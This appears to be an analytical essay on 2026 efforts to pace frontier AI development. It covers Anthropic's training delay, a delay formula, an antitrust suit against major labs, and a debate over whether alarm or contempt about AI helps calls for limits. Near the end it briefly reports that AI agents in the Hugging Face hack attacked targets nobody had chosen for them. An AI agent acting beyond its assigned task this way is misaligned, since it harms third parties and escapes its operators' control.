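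Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the AI industry should not police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei's reasons may still be right, but Anthropic's position is a good reason not to let him choose the terms.

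Anthropic had also argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. It would only "change who the front-runner is", according to a company statement relayed by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The effect on the best available AI can be written as:

delay at the frontier = the smaller of the leader's delay and its lead over the next company

If the leading company is one month ahead and pauses for six weeks, the best available AI is delayed by only one month, because a rival then takes the lead. If a company that is not in the lead pauses, the best available AI is not delayed. If every company paused, the delay would be the full six weeks.

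### What Anthropic has delayed

At the end of November, Anthropic adopted two measures that could slow its own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the training delay.

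The table separates these measures from earlier statements and decisions.

| Event | What the people or companies involved did | Delay to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Maven protest, 2018 | Google let a contract expire | None known |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Signers asked labs to stop training for six months | None known |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | Signers asked for tools to slow AI | None |
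| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Anthropic promised to admit evaluators | None |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Anthropic postponed pretraining and adopted a waiting period | At least six weeks for pretraining, plus 14 days before research use |

The six-week delay matters most. If it pushed back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, the time horizon of its best model would be about 23% shorter at any given date, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months. But the company can use its chips and researchers for other experiments until pretraining starts. In Gan's model, even stopping all research for six weeks at the start of an 18-month period would delay the end by only about 15 days if the company kept adding chips.

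The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If the old model remained available and the new one would have made research 20% faster, the wait would set research back by only about two days, by the same arithmetic as for his proposal.

These delays are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, since six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Companies also reschedule training for ordinary reasons such as late chips, so outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's delay would have happened anyway. Even so, a leading developer has publicly postponed training a frontier model, which is a much larger concession than anything the 2023 letter achieved.

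Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh reports. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a large fall might have discouraged other companies from doing the same. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. However, wanting to slow down is easier than postponing a training run.

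Public hostility probably did not cause Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again wrote mainly about the risks, which he thinks depend heavily on developers' choices. In an August passage quoted by Willison (2026), he had called the public's negative view of AI a crisis of trust that began decades ago. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and wrote that "actually curing cancer" would win people back. A company that took this seriously might respond to hostility by trying to make AI useful sooner.

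### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Altman and Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's proposal.

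American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. The subscribers argue that customers lose when companies agree to improve their products more slowly, much as they would if companies agreed to raise prices. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses, but they have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Showing that several executives praised the same idea isn't enough, because each could have reached that opinion independently.

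The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company's lawyers might tell its executives not to discuss training schedules with competitors at all. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

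They could both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Companies can cooperate fairly safely on research that makes AI less dangerous, such as by sharing a test for dangerous behavior, because this does not limit what anyone sells. A joint delay of new models would limit what they sell, so agreeing to one carries more legal risk.

A law requiring every company to wait would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. The labs would therefore take much less legal risk by asking Congress to impose a delay than by negotiating one in private.

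Public pressure can push companies to speed up as well as slow down. The plaintiffs in this suit are customers who object to slower progress.

### Contempt, alarm and the case for limits

People who want limits on AI disagree about which kind of criticism helps them. Some think that calling AI worthless makes limits harder to win, because legislators have little reason to restrict a product that does not do what its makers promise when customers can reject it themselves. In a related argument, Louis Rosenberg warns that denying AI's progress leaves people less prepared for its risks.

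Machine translation seems to be a counterexample, since criticism of its output helped end US government funding. But those critics persuaded the government, which was the main customer, while AI companies' customers are still paying.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that warnings about "AI" escaping human control help the companies that sell it. They say "AI" is a vague name for many different technologies, from chatbots to small programs that help doctors detect cancer, and that these warnings treat them all as a single powerful being. In their view, saying that a product could destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power" and so makes it look valuable.

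Luccioni and LaCroix also think that alarm draws attention away from present harms, such as pollution from data centers and the use of artists' work, and lets companies blame a mysterious machine for their own mistakes. Their example is the Hugging Face hack, which people often discuss as the behavior of rogue AI when they could discuss it as an ordinary security failure at OpenAI. They warn that expensive licensing rules could protect large labs from smaller competitors.

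They argue persuasively that a company should have to answer for what its agents do, however surprising the behavior is. But the danger is also real. The agents attacked targets that nobody had chosen for them, and more capable agents could do more damage.

The claim that alarm raises the value of AI companies is harder to test. Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei asked for a speed limit, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang complains that frightening predictions drive investors away. Huang did not measure the effect on investment, and neither did Luccioni and LaCroix.

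Luccioni and LaCroix are also more skeptical of AI's usefulness than recent evidence justifies. They cite an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. Much better models have come out since, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress considerably.

The campaigns of 2026 are a better test of both arguments, because their demands show what supporters had to believe.

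| Campaign | Main demand | Whether it depends on AI being powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Local data center campaigns | Refuse or pause permits | No |
| QuitGPT | Cancel ChatGPT | No |
| Creators' lawsuits | Payment, or an end to copying | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools to slow automated AI research | Yes |
| Supporters of the frontier AI bills | Power to delay or block dangerous models | Yes |

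Calling AI worthless does little harm to campaigns whose case doesn't depend on AI being powerful, and it may help some of them, such as local fights over data centers. But a senator persuaded that AI is useless has a reason to ignore bills on dangerous models. The worry about contempt for AI is therefore justified for the campaigns aimed most directly at frontier capability.

Alarm did not crowd out more practical complaints in 2026, though Luccioni and LaCroix had feared it might. Water, electricity and noise remained central to the fights over data centers, and opponents won almost all the local ballot measures. Alarm has not helped AI companies in every way, since it has led to bills that would let the government block their models. Anthropic circulated a weaker bill of its own.

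Luccioni and LaCroix have a stronger case when they say that protesters' targets are often unclear. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls, but a research institute can do little about permits for data centers elsewhere. Students blockading French high schools were more specific, since their complaints included an opaque algorithm for university admissions. The government could change or replace that algorithm without affecting the speed of AI research.

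Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to enforce existing laws on negligence, competition and consumer protection, and to write new ones for particular uses of AI, rather than adopt general rules. They mention a British law on models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado law on discrimination in hiring. Such laws can prevent serious harm, and people can support them without believing in superintelligence. But a company could obey both laws and still train its next frontier model on schedule, so slowing the development of the best systems would require other laws as well.
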